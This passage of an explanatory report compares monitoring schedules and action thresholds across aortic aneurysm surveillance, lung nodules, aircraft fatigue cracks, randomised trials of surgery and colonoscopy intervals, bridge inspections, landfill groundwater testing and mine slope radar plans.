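At the average growth rate of 1.3 mm a year, a 3.0 cm aneurysm would take 19 years to reach 5.5 cm. The interval in the table is only 7.4 years because in about one man in ten the aneurysm grows more than twice as fast as average. The schedule therefore depends more on the variation between patients than on the average rate.

### From the table to a schedule

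In the journal version, the team suggested scanning men with aneurysms of 3.0 to 3.9 cm every three years, those with aneurysms of 4.0 to 4.4 cm every two years, and those with aneurysms of 4.5 to 5.4 cm every year. On this schedule, an American patient whose aneurysm was 3.0 cm when found would have about seven scans instead of 15.

The first two tiers roughly satisfy both limits in the table. The third does not, since a man at 5.0 cm has a 10% chance of passing 5.5 cm within eight months. Only the rupture limit supports a yearly scan at that size, and even that limit is hard to meet near the top of the tier. Rupture rates roughly double with every 0.5 cm, so a 5.4 cm aneurysm would have a risk of slightly over 1% a year. Whether this matters depends on how harmful it is to find a 5.5 cm aneurysm some months late.

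Thompson and colleagues' full report also gives a more cautious version, with scans every two years up to 3.9 cm, every year from 4.0 to 4.9 cm and every six months from 5.0 cm. This version allows for large differences between the 18 studies. Smoking speeds growth by 0.35 mm a year and diabetes slows it by 0.51 mm, but adjusting for both, and for size, left most of the variation between studies unexplained. At 5.0 cm, the time to a 10% chance of crossing the threshold was 0.7 years on average, but in a new population it could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.2 years, so a clinic that adopts the average interval is assuming that its own patients are average.

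The 2024 guideline of the European Society for Vascular Surgery (ESVS) follows the cautious version for men, except that it allows three years between scans for aneurysms up to 3.9 cm. England has kept its yearly and three-monthly scans.

Women's aneurysms grow about as fast as men's but rupture about four times as often at every size. A woman's aneurysm at 4.5 cm has about the same rupture risk as a man's at 5.5 cm. Scanning women more often does little to reduce this risk if surgeons still wait until 5.5 cm to operate. But a lower threshold would mean more operations, which are also riskier for women. In American records, 3.2% of women died after repair with a stent inserted through an artery, compared with 1.8% of men.

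ESVS recommends scans every six months for women with aneurysms of 4.5 cm or more, but keeps the three-year interval for women below 4.0 cm. On RESCAN's figures, a woman with a 3.5 cm aneurysm reaches a 1% chance of rupture after 2.1 years, so her risk would pass the limit that the men in Leicestershire chose before her next scan. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6 years) because it depends on few ruptures.

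### What longer intervals would save

The RESCAN team put their growth and rupture rates into a cost model of the English programme and compared seven schedules. The best schedule scanned small aneurysms every two years instead of every year and kept the three-monthly scans unchanged. It saved £2.57 for each man invited to screening. It also reduced health slightly, a loss worth £1.24 per man when the team valued a year of life in full health at £20,000. With 260,000 men invited each year, the saving would be about £660,000 and the loss about 16 years of life in full health.

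Moving the three-monthly scans to every six months gave a net gain of only 10 pence per man. Scanning small aneurysms every six months instead of every year cost £3.09 per man more than it was worth. Both sums are small in a programme that then cost about £300 per man invited, including aneurysm treatment. They fit the earlier finding that total cost changes little when an interval is somewhat longer or shorter than the best one.

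The model imperfectly reproduced the ten-year results of the trial it was based on. The team doubted that the saving justified a change, because the programme would have to admit that it expected slightly worse results for patients.

### Whether newer records change the intervals

Most RESCAN patients entered surveillance when more people smoked and fewer took statins, so their aneurysms might have grown faster than today's. To check this, ESVS commissioned a new meta-analysis of 43 studies published from 2015 onwards, with 28,277 patients. Average growth was 2.38 mm a year, compared with 2.2 mm in RESCAN. ESVS concluded that the RESCAN intervals were still valid.

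That conclusion is reasonable, but an unchanged average only weakly supports it, because intervals depend on the patients with the fastest growth. The new average may also be too high. Growth was 1.88 mm a year in randomised trials and 2.09 mm in the studies least prone to bias. If those figures are more accurate, the intervals could be somewhat longer.

Rupture has also been rare in England. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* reports 31 ruptures among men in the English programme between 2009 and 2017, 29 of them fatal. At 5.0 to 5.4 cm the rate was 0.40 per 100 men per year, compared with RESCAN's 0.64 at 5.0 cm. These men were on England's own schedule, with a scan every three months from 4.5 cm. ESVS says the low rates demonstrate that the RESCAN schedule is safe. The rates support RESCAN's estimate that small aneurysms seldom rupture,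 but they cannot show what would happen if men at 5.2 cm waited six months or a year between scans.

England discharges men whose aorta measures under 3.0 cm, but in the long-running British screening trial, some men below that threshold had ruptures eight or more years after their first scan. About half of those ruptures were in men whose aorta had first measured 2.5 to 2.9 cm. ESVS now advises doctors to consider scanning that group again after five years.

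### Lung nodules and doubling time

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan. Most are harmless scars or patches of inflammation, but a few are early cancers. Doctors use size to decide which nodules to follow, then use growth to judge which are probably cancer. The growth rate also helps them estimate how soon a nodule will be large.

A tumour grows by cell division, so doctors assume exponential growth and express its speed as a *volume doubling time* (VDT). If a nodule has volume *V*₁ on one scan and *V*₂ on another *t* days later, then

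VDT = *t* / log₂(*V*₂ / *V*₁)

A nodule that grows from 100 to 150 mm³ in 180 days has completed 0.58 of a doubling, so its volume doubling time is about 308 days. Most solid lung cancers double in roughly 100 to 400 days. A nodule that doubles within two or three weeks is more likely to be an infection, so very fast growth is often less worrying than moderate growth.

The British Thoracic Society's 2015 guideline bases its schedule on these figures. Patients with a solid nodule under 5 mm across, or under 80 mm³, need no follow-up. Those with a nodule of about 6 to 8 mm have follow-up scans three months and one year after the first scan. If the volume doubling time (VDT) is 400 days or less, doctors investigate further and consider treatment. Between 400 and 600 days, they consider a biopsy or more scans, and above 600 days they may discharge the patient. The Dutch-Belgian NELSON screening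 trial also used a 400-day limit.

Measurement error determines how soon a second scan is useful. Under the guideline, a change in volume counts as growth only if it is at least 25%, because repeated scans of an unchanged nodule can differ by nearly that much. A nodule with a volume doubling time of 400 days grows by only 17% in three months and takes over four months to grow by 25%. A three-month scan can therefore detect growth only in faster cancers, those with a doubling time of up to about 280 days. After a year, the 400-day nodule has grown by 88%, well above the threshold.

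Measurement error is harder to tell from growth when doctors measure diameter instead of volume. When a 6 mm nodule doubles in volume, its diameter increases only to 7.6 mm. If a radiologist reads an unchanged 6 mm nodule as 6.5 mm after three months, the nodule appears to have grown 27% in volume, with a volume doubling time (VDT) of about 260 days. The guideline therefore recommends software-measured volumes over diameters, and two years of stability instead of one when doctors have only diameters.

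Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for screening scans, uses a simpler rate trigger. In its 2022 version, growth means an increase of more than 1.5 mm in average diameter within 12 months. An increase of 1.5 mm in a year corresponds to a VDT of about 380 days for a 6 mm nodule and over 700 days for a 12 mm one, so the trigger is more sensitive for large nodules. The same version also escalates nodules that grow over several scans without ever exceeding 1.5 mm in a year.

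### Fatigue cracks and Paris's law

Metal parts under repeated load develop cracks that lengthen slightly with each cycle. In an aircraft fuselage, one cycle is roughly one flight, because the cabin is pressurised and then depressurised. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that growth per cycle follows a simple law over much of a crack's life:

d*a* / d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

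Here *a* is the crack length, *N* is the number of cycles, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each material. Δ*K* is the range of stress intensity at the crack tip in each cycle. It is proportional to the range of stress in the part and to the square root of the crack length. A crack therefore grows faster as it lengthens, because the stress intensity at its tip increases.

The exponent *m* determines how sharply growth accelerates. If *m* is 2, the crack lengthens by a constant percentage per flight, which is exponential growth. For many aircraft alloys *m* is closer to 3, so each doubling in length takes about 30% fewer flights than the one before. For *m* = 3, the number of flights a crack takes to grow from length *a*₁ to *a*₂ is proportional to 1/√*a*₁ − 1/√*a*₂.

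Suppose that inspectors can reliably find a crack of 4 mm, that the part could fail at 64 mm, and that growth from one to the other takes 20,000 flights. These numbers are invented, but the proportions follow from the law:

| Crack length | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 mm | 7,800 |
| 8 to 16 mm | 5,500 |
| 16 to 32 mm | 3,900 |
| 32 to 64 mm | 2,800 |

After 10,000 flights the crack is about 10 mm long, and 10,000 flights remain before failure. An engineer who drew a straight line through its growth so far would expect another 86,000.

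Under *damage tolerance* rules, which the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted for new airliner designs in 1978, manufacturers must assume that cracks will occur and show that inspectors will find them in time. They calculate how many flights a crack takes to grow from a reliably detectable length to a critical one, then divide that number by a safety factor, usually two or three. The US Air Force uses two, which would mean an inspection every 10,000 flights in this example. If an inspector just misses a crack at 4 mm, the next inspection finds it at about 10 mm. By the following inspection the crack is critical, so inspectors have only one good chance to catch it. With a factor of three, they have two good chances, at about 7 and 16 mm.

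Because the crack spends most of its life short, better detection gains far more time than tolerating longer cracks. Finding cracks at 2 mm instead of 4 mm would add 55% to the 20,000 flights, while strengthening the part to survive a 128 mm crack would add about 10%. Load also matters. With *m* = 3, stresses 10% higher than planned shorten the time by a quarter, which uses up much of a safety factor of two.

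Engineers can record the whole course of crack growth by loading test pieces until they break. Doctors' records of aneurysm growth are less complete because surgery interrupts them just as they become most informative.

### What growth records leave out

RESCAN stopped following each patient at the first reading of 5.5 cm or more. Fast growers reach that size sooner, so the patients with the longest records are mostly slow growers, and analyzing only long records would underestimate growth. *Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data* explains that ending surveillance this way need not bias a growth model, because the model can account for patients leaving if the reading that caused them to leave is in the data. RESCAN therefore kept the reading that ended each patient's surveillance.

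Surgery for other reasons is harder to correct for. *Joint modelling of longitudinal and time-to-event data* reports that doctors in the British screening trial also considered operating on smaller aneurysms that caused symptoms. Some of these might soon have ruptured, which their diameters alone would not have shown. The recorded rupture rates therefore apply to patients who can have surgery when symptoms appear, and may be too low for places where such surgery is hard to get.

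Measurement error affects records from mixed equipment most. In the four RESCAN studies that used both CT and ultrasound, CT diameters were 1.8 to 3.9 mm larger. For a 4.0 cm aneurysm, that difference equals nine to 18 months of growth, but it stayed constant within each study, so the team could subtract it.

Random error also makes patients seem to differ more than they do. In the Barcelona records analysed in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Growth Rate*, aneurysms of 3.0 to 4.0 cm grew by an average of 0.78 mm a year, with a standard deviation of 2.34 mm. The paper estimates that only 1% of men at 3.5 to 4.0 cm would reach 5.5 cm within 7.5 years. If the whole standard deviation reflected real differences between people, about a quarter would. Some of it is certainly measurement error, but 1% still seems too low, given that RESCAN's figure for men at 3.5 cm is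 10% after five years. The Barcelona growth rates also come from only 291 hospital patients, so the RESCAN intervals are the safer guide.

Such records are weakest on rare events. *Joint modelling* had 20 ruptures in 5,281 person-years of follow-up. RESCAN had 178 among 11,262 men, enough to estimate an average rupture rate but not to explain why the rate differed between studies. The rupture counts are also uncertain, since none of the 14 published studies the team reviewed gave its criteria for diagnosing a rupture.

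Rare fast growers are also hard to study. RESCAN can estimate growth quite well for the fastest tenth of patients, but its estimate for the fastest one in a thousand depends heavily on the assumption that growth rates follow a bell curve. Some of these patients may not appear in the data as fast growers. If an aneurysm measures 4.2 cm, then expands quickly and ruptures before the next scan, its record contains only slow growth and a rupture at a small size. Nobody can tell from that record whether an earlier scan would have caught the change.

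Growth records also cannot show whether operating at the threshold helps. Researchers can use them to estimate when an aneurysm will reach 5.5 cm and how often smaller ones rupture, but nearly everyone who reaches 5.5 cm and is fit for surgery is offered it. The few left untreated are mostly too ill for an operation, so their deaths don't reliably show what would happen to healthier patients who waited. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign similar patients to early surgery or continued monitoring.

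## Randomised trials of waiting, acting and checking less often

In the early 1990s, researchers in Britain and the United States began randomly assigning patients with small aneurysms to early surgery or surveillance, to test whether to wait for the action threshold before operating. Trials in bowel cancer prevention have instead tested how often to check people who are waiting.

### Early surgery or surveillance to 5.5 cm

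The UK Small Aneurysm Trial enrolled 1,090 patients aged 60 to 76 with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.5 cm. It assigned 563 to early open surgery, in which the surgeon opens the abdomen and sews in an artificial section of artery, and 527 to surveillance. The surveillance group had an ultrasound scan every six months, or every three months once the aneurysm reached 5.0 cm. Surgeons recommended repair if the aneurysm passed 5.5 cm, grew by more than 1 cm in a year or caused symptoms. This rule closely resembled the one England uses now.

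About one in 20 patients died within 30 days of early surgery, so survival was lower in that group at first. The survival curves crossed after three years, and at eight years mortality was 7.2 percentage points lower in the early-surgery group. Part of that gap may have arisen because more patients in the early-surgery group quit smoking. Mean survival was similar, at 6.7 years with early surgery and 6.5 with surveillance. After 12 years, 63.9% of the early-surgery group and 67.3% of the surveillance group had died (Powell, Brown and colleagues, 2007, *Final 12-year follow-up of surgery versus surveillance*), a difference that chance could easily explain. Early surgery cost an estimated £1,326 (17%) more per patient.

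Three-quarters of the surveillance group eventually had a repair, so for most patients surveillance postponed surgery rather than avoiding it. Waiting might have made the operation more dangerous, since patients were older and their aneurysms larger by then. The 30-day death rate was higher, at 6.3% against 5.0%, but that difference was also within the range of chance.

The American trial, ADAM, had a similar result with safer surgery. *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports on 1,136 patients aged 50 to 79 with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm, followed for an average of 4.9 years. Patients under surveillance had a scan every six months. Only 2.7% of the immediate-repair group died from the operation, yet overall deaths were 21% more frequent in that group than in the surveillance group. The true effect could plausibly range from 5% fewer deaths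 to 54% more. Eleven patients under surveillance had a rupture, a rate of 0.6% a year, and seven of them died. By the end of the study, 62% of the surveillance group had had a repair.

*Immediate open repair vs surveillance in patients with small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2013) found no significant survival benefit from immediate repair, even for the largest aneurysms below 5.5 cm. It pooled 2,226 patients from the two trials to check whether the average results hid a benefit for patients with aneurysms near that size.

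The evidence is much weaker for women, who made up about a sixth of the British patients and under 1% of the American ones. In the British trial, rupture caused 12 of the 85 deaths among women and 19 of the 411 among men. Vascular News' *No life years gained from early surgery* concludes that 5.5 cm is too high a limit for women, but the British trial did not test a lower one.

### Whether the results still apply

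*The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* traces the threshold to the two trials of open surgery and notes that endovascular repair, the stent procedure mentioned earlier, has since become more common. If repair is now safer, it should be worthwhile for smaller aneurysms.

ADAM's surgery was already about as safe as planned repair in England in 2013, and early repair still did not help. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* describes two trials, CAESAR and PIVOTAL, which together compared early endovascular repair with surveillance in 1,088 patients. Neither showed a survival benefit. *Early EVAR and surveillance appear to be safe for small aneurysms*, in Vascular News, reports that 15 patients died in each PIVOTAL group over an average of 20 months.

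PIVOTAL had too few deaths to rule out that early repair halved or doubled mortality, and its 20 months of follow-up were short for patients who may live with a stent for 15 years. These trials also barely address how waiting affects the durability of a later repair. According to *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability*, an aneurysm's size before endovascular repair is related to how well the repair lasts, so waiting might lead to a worse repair even if it is safe in the meantime. However, this evidence comes from patient records, and people with larger aneurysms may differ in other ways.

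The risk of waiting may have fallen too. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* covers 25,040 patients under surveillance and reports a 0.3% incidence of rupture for aneurysms below 5.5 cm. It also suggests a low risk at 5.5 to 6.0 cm, although an earlier analysis of patients unfit for surgery, cited in *A primer*, found a rupture rate of 3.5% a year at that size. Because safer surgery favours a lower threshold while rarer rupture favours a higher one, the age of the trials does not show whether 5.5 cm is too high, too low or still right.

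### ProtecT and a rule based on rate

The British ProtecT trial tested waiting in localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate. Many of these cancers never cause harm, and treatment often has harmful side effects. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports from the trial's first six years of questionnaires that surgery impairs sexual function and bladder control, and that radiotherapy affects sexual and bowel function.

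Between 1999 and 2009, blood tests led to a diagnosis of localised cancer in 2,664 men, and the researchers randomised 1,643 of them, according to Spohn and Grosu (2024), in *Fünfzehn-Jahres Ergebnisse nach Monitoring, Operation oder Strahlentherapie aufgrund eines Prostatakarzinoms*. The tests measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years:

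| Outcome | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Metastases (distant spread) | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths are small enough to be chance, but so few men died that the trial could have missed a modest effect. On these counts, monitoring could plausibly have caused between one fewer and almost three more deaths per 100 men than surgery. Metastases were about twice as common under monitoring, and chance is a poor explanation for that. This evidence gives a man little reason to prefer surgery if he mainly wants to avoid dying of prostate cancer, but some reason, to weigh against the side effects, if he also wants to avoid living with metastatic cancer.

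Nurses ran much of the monitoring. *Establishing nurse-led active surveillance for men with localised prostate cancer* (Wade, Holding and colleagues, 2015) evaluates this model of care. The nurses measured PSA every three months in the first year and every six to 12 months after that. A rise of at least 50% within 12 months triggered a review. The man and his doctors could then repeat the test, order further investigations, begin treatment or carry on monitoring. About 60% of the monitoring group had surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years.

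The PSA rule was based only on the rate of increase and had no action threshold for the level itself. A 50% rise in a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 20 months. PSA that doubled every two years would rise by only 41% a year and never set off the trigger, even though it would be 32 times its original level after a decade. Doctors might still have noticed the problem, because other signs of progression could also prompt a review. But a relative rate trigger needs to be paired with a level threshold to catch steady growth that falls just short of the trigger rate.

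Doctors now usually call this approach active surveillance and use it mainly for low-risk cancers, whereas over a third of ProtecT's participants had cancers that would now be classed as intermediate or high risk. Unlike in ProtecT, doctors now use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to find suspicious areas and aim the biopsy needle at them. They also repeat biopsies at planned times, even if PSA is stable, to detect a more aggressive cancer that a blood test would miss. ProtecT's metastasis figures are therefore probably too high for a low-risk man under surveillance today, but the trial cannot show by how much.

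### Checking less often after polyp removal

Adenomas are benign bowel polyps, a few of which turn into cancer over many years. Doctors look for them by colonoscopy, using a camera on a flexible tube, and remove any they find during the same procedure, so lead time is close to zero. But colonoscopy requires an unpleasant bowel preparation and occasionally injures the patient, so doctors don't want to do it more often than necessary.

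The US National Polyp Study, published in 1993, randomly assigned 1,418 patients to have colonoscopies one and three years after adenoma removal, or at three years only. Doctors found new adenomas in 41.7% of the group examined twice and 32.0% of the group examined once. They found advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancerous, in 3.3% of each group. The extra examination at one year had mostly found small growths that could have been removed later.

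A Japanese trial supported much the same conclusion, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2020). Among patients who followed their assigned schedule, doctors found advanced growths in 1.7% of those examined at one and three years and 2.1% of those examined only at three years. All these patients had two rounds of colonoscopy to clear the bowel of growths before the comparison began. The result therefore supports a longer interval after thorough initial examinations, but may not hold where the first examination missed something.

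Neither trial tested an interval longer than three years. Guideline writers still relied on the American result when they recommended three-year checks for some patients. That result justified dropping the examination at one year, but it provided no evidence that four or five years would be too long.

A much larger European trial, EPoS II, has now tested a five-year wait before the first follow-up colonoscopy. *Starting Surveillance Colonoscopy After High-Risk Adenoma Removal* (Barbor, 2026) summarises its interim results. The researchers enrolled 10,799 patients aged 40 to 74 at 49 centres in eight countries. All had had high-risk adenomas removed, meaning three or more adenomas, or one that was at least 10 mm across or looked abnormal in certain ways under the microscope. One group had its first follow-up colonoscopy after five years, while the other had colonoscopies after three and five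 years.

EPoS II is a *noninferiority* trial, meaning that the researchers decided in advance how much extra harm they would accept from the less intensive schedule, then tested whether the data ruled out anything worse. After five years, 0.77% of patients in the five-year group had developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.82% in the three-year group, so the longer interval met the criterion. Three patients in the five-year group and two in the three-year group died of bowel cancer. The longer interval cut the number of colonoscopies from 8,614 to 4,434.

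Doctors found more with the extra examination, including advanced adenomas in 14.55% of patients, against 11.07% without it. The investigators doubt that this will matter much, since advanced adenomas grow slowly and a later colonoscopy may catch them before they turn malignant. If they are wrong, the extra cancers would probably appear after year five, too late for this interim analysis to show them. OTS's *Darmkrebs-Vorsorge* (2026), a press release from the Medical University of Vienna, says that the decisive analysis will come at ten years. It also quotes a co-author, Monika Ferlitsch, on the need to remove every relevant polyp completely at the first examination. Guideline bodies have already begun to review their advice, according to Europa Press' *Un estudio confirma que retrasar de tres a cinco años la vigilancia*.

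For people with only one or two small adenomas, researchers are testing even longer gaps between colonoscopies. EPoS I compares colonoscopy after five years with colonoscopy after ten (Onderzoek met mensen, *The European Polyp Surveillance study*). In the United States, the National Cancer Institute's *FORTE Colorectal Cancer Prevention Trial* describes a plan to enrol 9,500 people and compare examinations at five and ten years with one at ten years only. FORTE began in 2022 and was adding over 130 people a month in early 2026, according to NRG Oncology's *Cancer Prevention Month* (2026). Its main results are expected in November 2035 (registry record, *Five or Ten Year Colonoscopy for 1-2 Non-Advanced Adenomatous Polyps*). Testing a ten-year interval can hardly take less time, and colonoscopy may have changed by then.

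FORTE's organisers plan to watch for colonoscopies outside the assigned schedule. If many people in the ten-year group are examined after six or seven years, the two groups' results will become more alike. This makes success less likely in a trial that looks for a benefit, but more likely in a noninferiority trial, where a longer interval can appear safe because few people waited that long.

### The lengthening intervals in NELSON

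The NELSON trial, mentioned earlier for its use of volume doubling time, is often cited as evidence on how long people can go between lung scans. Its researchers randomly assigned current and former smokers to screening or no screening. Over ten years, men in the screening group had 24% fewer deaths from lung cancer. All of the roughly 7,900 people in that group had the same schedule, with a scan at the start and three more at intervals of one, two and then two and a half years.

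Doctors diagnosed five lung cancers between scans in the one-year interval, 19 in the two-year interval and 28 in the last and longest interval. Longer intervals leave more time for cancers to appear, but the number per year also rose, from 5 to 9.5 to 11. Of the cancers found at the final scan, after the longest interval, 17% were at a late stage, compared with 7% at the scan after the one-year interval.

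These figures suggest that two and a half years is too long for this group, but participants were not randomised to different intervals. Everyone had the intervals in the same order, so participants were several years older during the longest one, and lung cancer becomes more common with age. The one-year interval also came just after the first scan, which had detected cancers that had built up over years. Because NELSON randomised the whole sequence of scans, it shows that the sequence saved lives but cannot separate the effect of a longer gap from the effects of age and earlier scans.

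The Italian MILD trial randomly assigned 2,376 people to scans every year or every two years. Lung cancer deaths over ten years were similar in the two groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a much higher death rate with either schedule.

### What randomisation can establish

A randomised trial tests a whole rule. In the aneurysm trials, surveillance led to about as many deaths as early repair. Patients under surveillance had frequent scans, and competent surgeons operated if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm or caused symptoms. The trials did not show how much each part of this rule contributed to the result. A hospital that adopts the threshold but scans half as often, or takes six months to arrange surgery, is using a rule that the trials did not test.

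A trial that compares early repair with waiting until 5.5 cm cannot show that 5.5 cm is the best threshold. Waiting until 5.0 or 6.0 cm might have given the same result or a better one. To find out, researchers would have to assign patients to different thresholds, and the differences in outcome would be small. Four possible thresholds and three monitoring intervals already make 12 rules to compare. In practice, researchers test one or two, and planners use growth models to choose among the rest.

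Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a longer interval doubled the chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, more than twice as many as EPoS II enrolled in total. Even common outcomes can be hard to study when there are few patients. *Endoscopic Surveillance in Serrated Polyposis Syndrome* describes a trial that compared colonoscopy every two years with colonoscopy every three years in 131 patients with an uncommon condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Because the trial was so small, it had to count advanced growths instead of cancers.

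Trials also need many similar cases with independent outcomes. Aneurysms are suitable because thousands of men have one measuring 4.5 cm, and one man's rupture does not affect another's. A town below a single unstable slope has only one case, so it cannot randomise. Developers release only a few of the most capable AI models each year, and serious misuse of one could harm people everywhere, including those in any comparison group. Airlines have enough aircraft for a trial, but no regulator would let them inspect half their fleet less often to measure the increase in failures. For these hazards, the nearest substitute for a trial is the record of inspection schedules already in use, including the accidents that happened despite them.

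## Inspection regimes in service and their failures

Bridges, landfills and open-pit mines have had tiered monitoring schedules for years. Their records include problems that growth models and trials mostly leave out, such as inspectors who disagree about what they see and owners who don't act on the reports.

### Bridges and the two-year default

The United States introduced national bridge inspection standards in 1971, after the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed and killed 46 people. USACE (2026), the Army Corps of Engineers' bulletin for its own bridges, gives default intervals of 24 months for routine inspections and 60 months for underwater ones. These defaults are the same for old and new bridges and, unlike aircraft inspection intervals, are not based on a crack-growth calculation for each structure.

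Since 2022, the interval has depended more on condition and risk. Inspectors rate the main parts of a bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). If any part scores 3 or less, the interval drops to 12 months. A state may wait up to 48 months if all the main parts score at least 6 and the bridge meets other conditions, for example on load capacity. A panel can also assess how likely each kind of damage is and how serious it would be, which allows intervals of up to 72 months. The rule in the Federal Register (2022) also allows inspections to be up to three months late, so a 24-month interval can last 27 months.

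The trade magazine ENR reported that more than 39,000 of the country's 616,096 bridges already had longer inspection intervals. According to Transport Topics' *FHWA to Extend Inspection Requirements for Bridges*, the Federal Highway Administration expected the new rule to move many more bridges to 48-month intervals and to cut costs.

These tiers depend on accurate ratings. In an experiment that the agency published in 2001, 49 inspectors independently rated the same bridges, and each part received four or five different scores on average. A part that deserves a 5 can therefore easily get a 6, which may double the time until its next inspection.

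Three well-known bridge failures had little to do with the interval, since inspectors were visiting each bridge about once a year:

- In May 2021, engineers found a steel beam almost completely fractured on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, whose closure The Trucker's *New FHWA rules allow for longer intervals between bridge inspections* mentions. Earlier footage showed that the crack had been there since at least 2019, and inspectors had missed it.
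- The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed in January 2022 after more than ten years with a poor rating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the city had repeatedly failed to act on inspectors' maintenance recommendations.
- The Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 and killed 13 people. The NTSB traced the collapse to connecting plates that the designers had made about half as thick as they should have been. Inspectors look for deterioration, so they had no reason to check the original calculations.

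### Landfills and false alarms

Chemicals that leak from a landfill usually spread slowly through the groundwater. US rules require operators to sample wells around the site and compare the results with background levels, normally from wells that the landfill cannot have affected. eCFR's *Detection monitoring program*, the federal rule for municipal landfills, requires tests for a standard list of metals and organic chemicals at least every six months. A state can extend the interval to a year after considering how fast the groundwater flows and how far it has to travel to reach a well. If the groundwater flows at 30 metres a year, contamination moves only 15 metres between half-yearly samples.

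A statistically significant increase in one chemical at one well triggers the next tier. The operator has 14 days to record the finding and notify the state, and 90 days to set up assessment monitoring, which covers a longer list of chemicals. EPA's *Assessment Monitoring Program* allows another 90 days for the first step of that programme, which then repeats every year. If a chemical significantly exceeds its protection standard, often the drinking-water limit, the operator must start assessing clean-up options within 90 days, then choose one and carry it out. Under the parallel rule for some other waste sites, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Assessment monitoring program*, the operator can return to detection monitoring only when the chemicals on the longer list are at or below background levels.

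With so many tests, false alarms are a serious problem. The standard list has 62 chemicals, so a landfill with ten wells makes 620 comparisons in each half-yearly round. At a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison, the operator could expect about six false alarms a round. A stricter test would reduce that number but miss more real leaks, so the federal rules forbid a false-alarm rate below 1% for individual comparisons. A better solution is to take a second sample before escalating. If the errors are independent, requiring both samples to show an increase cuts false alarms to about one every eight years.

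An operator can also avoid escalation by showing that another source, natural variation or an error caused the increase. If it cannot do so within 90 days, it has to begin assessment monitoring. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to stay in the lower tier. But a qualified groundwater scientist can certify the explanation without the state's approval, and the operator can choose and pay that scientist.

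Operators and environmental groups complain about opposite errors. The trade publication Waste360's *How To Comply With Landfill Monitoring Regs* warns that badly run monitoring can trigger expensive and unnecessary clean-ups. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project and Earthjustice studied coal-ash sites, which have similar rules. They found unsafe groundwater at 91% of 292 power plants, but the owners of only about half of the contaminated plants agreed that a clean-up was necessary. Both groups campaign against coal pollution, but the readings came from the companies. If the groups are right, the regime is better at detecting contamination than at getting it cleaned up.

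### Mine slopes and the duty to evacuate

A mine slope can go from slow creep to collapse in days, so large mines scan their walls continuously with radar. A *trigger action response plan* (TARP) specifies what staff must do at each level of movement. Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams, in *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine*, describe three such plans at a copper mine in Utah:

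| Level | Jordan Slide (loose, soil-like rock) | Lark Quartzite (shallow wedge) | O-Slide (deep, slow block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 18 mm/day | Under 2.5 mm/day | Under 0.5 mm/day |
| 2 | 18 to 114 mm/day | 2.5 to 5 mm/day | Over 1.3 mm/day |
| 3 | Over 114 mm/day, or speed up by 30% | Over 5 mm/day, or speed doubled | Over 19 mm/day, or speed up by 50% over 48 hours |
| 4 | Collapse predicted within 36 hours | Collapse predicted within 2 days | Trend towards collapse within 7 days |

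A fifth level covers unexpected collapses. The tiers depend mainly on speed because engineers can rarely tell how far a slope can move before it fails. The thresholds differ greatly between slopes. At 10 mm a day, the Jordan Slide would be at level 1 and routine work would continue, but the Lark Quartzite would be at level 3 and the mine would clear the area below it.

Lead time also affects the plan. Staff could clear the road below the Jordan Slide and the bottom of the pit in under three hours, so evacuation could wait until level 4. The Lark Quartzite could go from first movement to collapse in about 12 days and skip levels on the way, so evacuation came at level 3. On the O-Slide, the mine paused digging at level 2 to try to stop the movement altogether. When the slope sped up in early 2019, the mine also removed weight from the top and built a supporting bank at the bottom. By July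 the slope was slowing, although dry weather may have helped.

The mine's general rules treat a loss of radar coverage as a level 4 event, so missing data leads to an evacuation. Heavy rain, typically 25 mm in 24 hours, is enough for level 3 whatever the speed. Staff usually need at least 24 hours of steady speed or a clear slowdown before they can lower the level.

Plans at other mines are often based on less evidence. Shellam and Coggan, in *Analysis of velocity and acceleration trends using slope stability radar*, note that engineers without local records often choose arbitrary thresholds or borrow them from other sites. The table shows why borrowing can be dangerous. The level 3 trigger speed for the Jordan Slide is more than 20 times that for the Lark Quartzite.

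### Predicting a collapse from inverse velocity

The level 4 triggers rely on a method that the Japanese researcher Fukuzono published in 1985, after experiments with artificial rain on soil slopes. As a slope accelerates towards collapse, 1 divided by its velocity falls towards zero, often in a nearly straight line. In that case

1/*V* = *A*(*t*_f − *t*)

where *V* is the velocity, *t* is the time, *t*_f is the time of collapse and *A* is a constant for that slope. Suppose that radar gives these invented readings:

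| Day | Velocity (mm/day) | Inverse velocity (days/mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.02 |

The inverse velocity falls by 0.01 each day, so it will reach zero on day 10. An engineer could have made that forecast on day 5.

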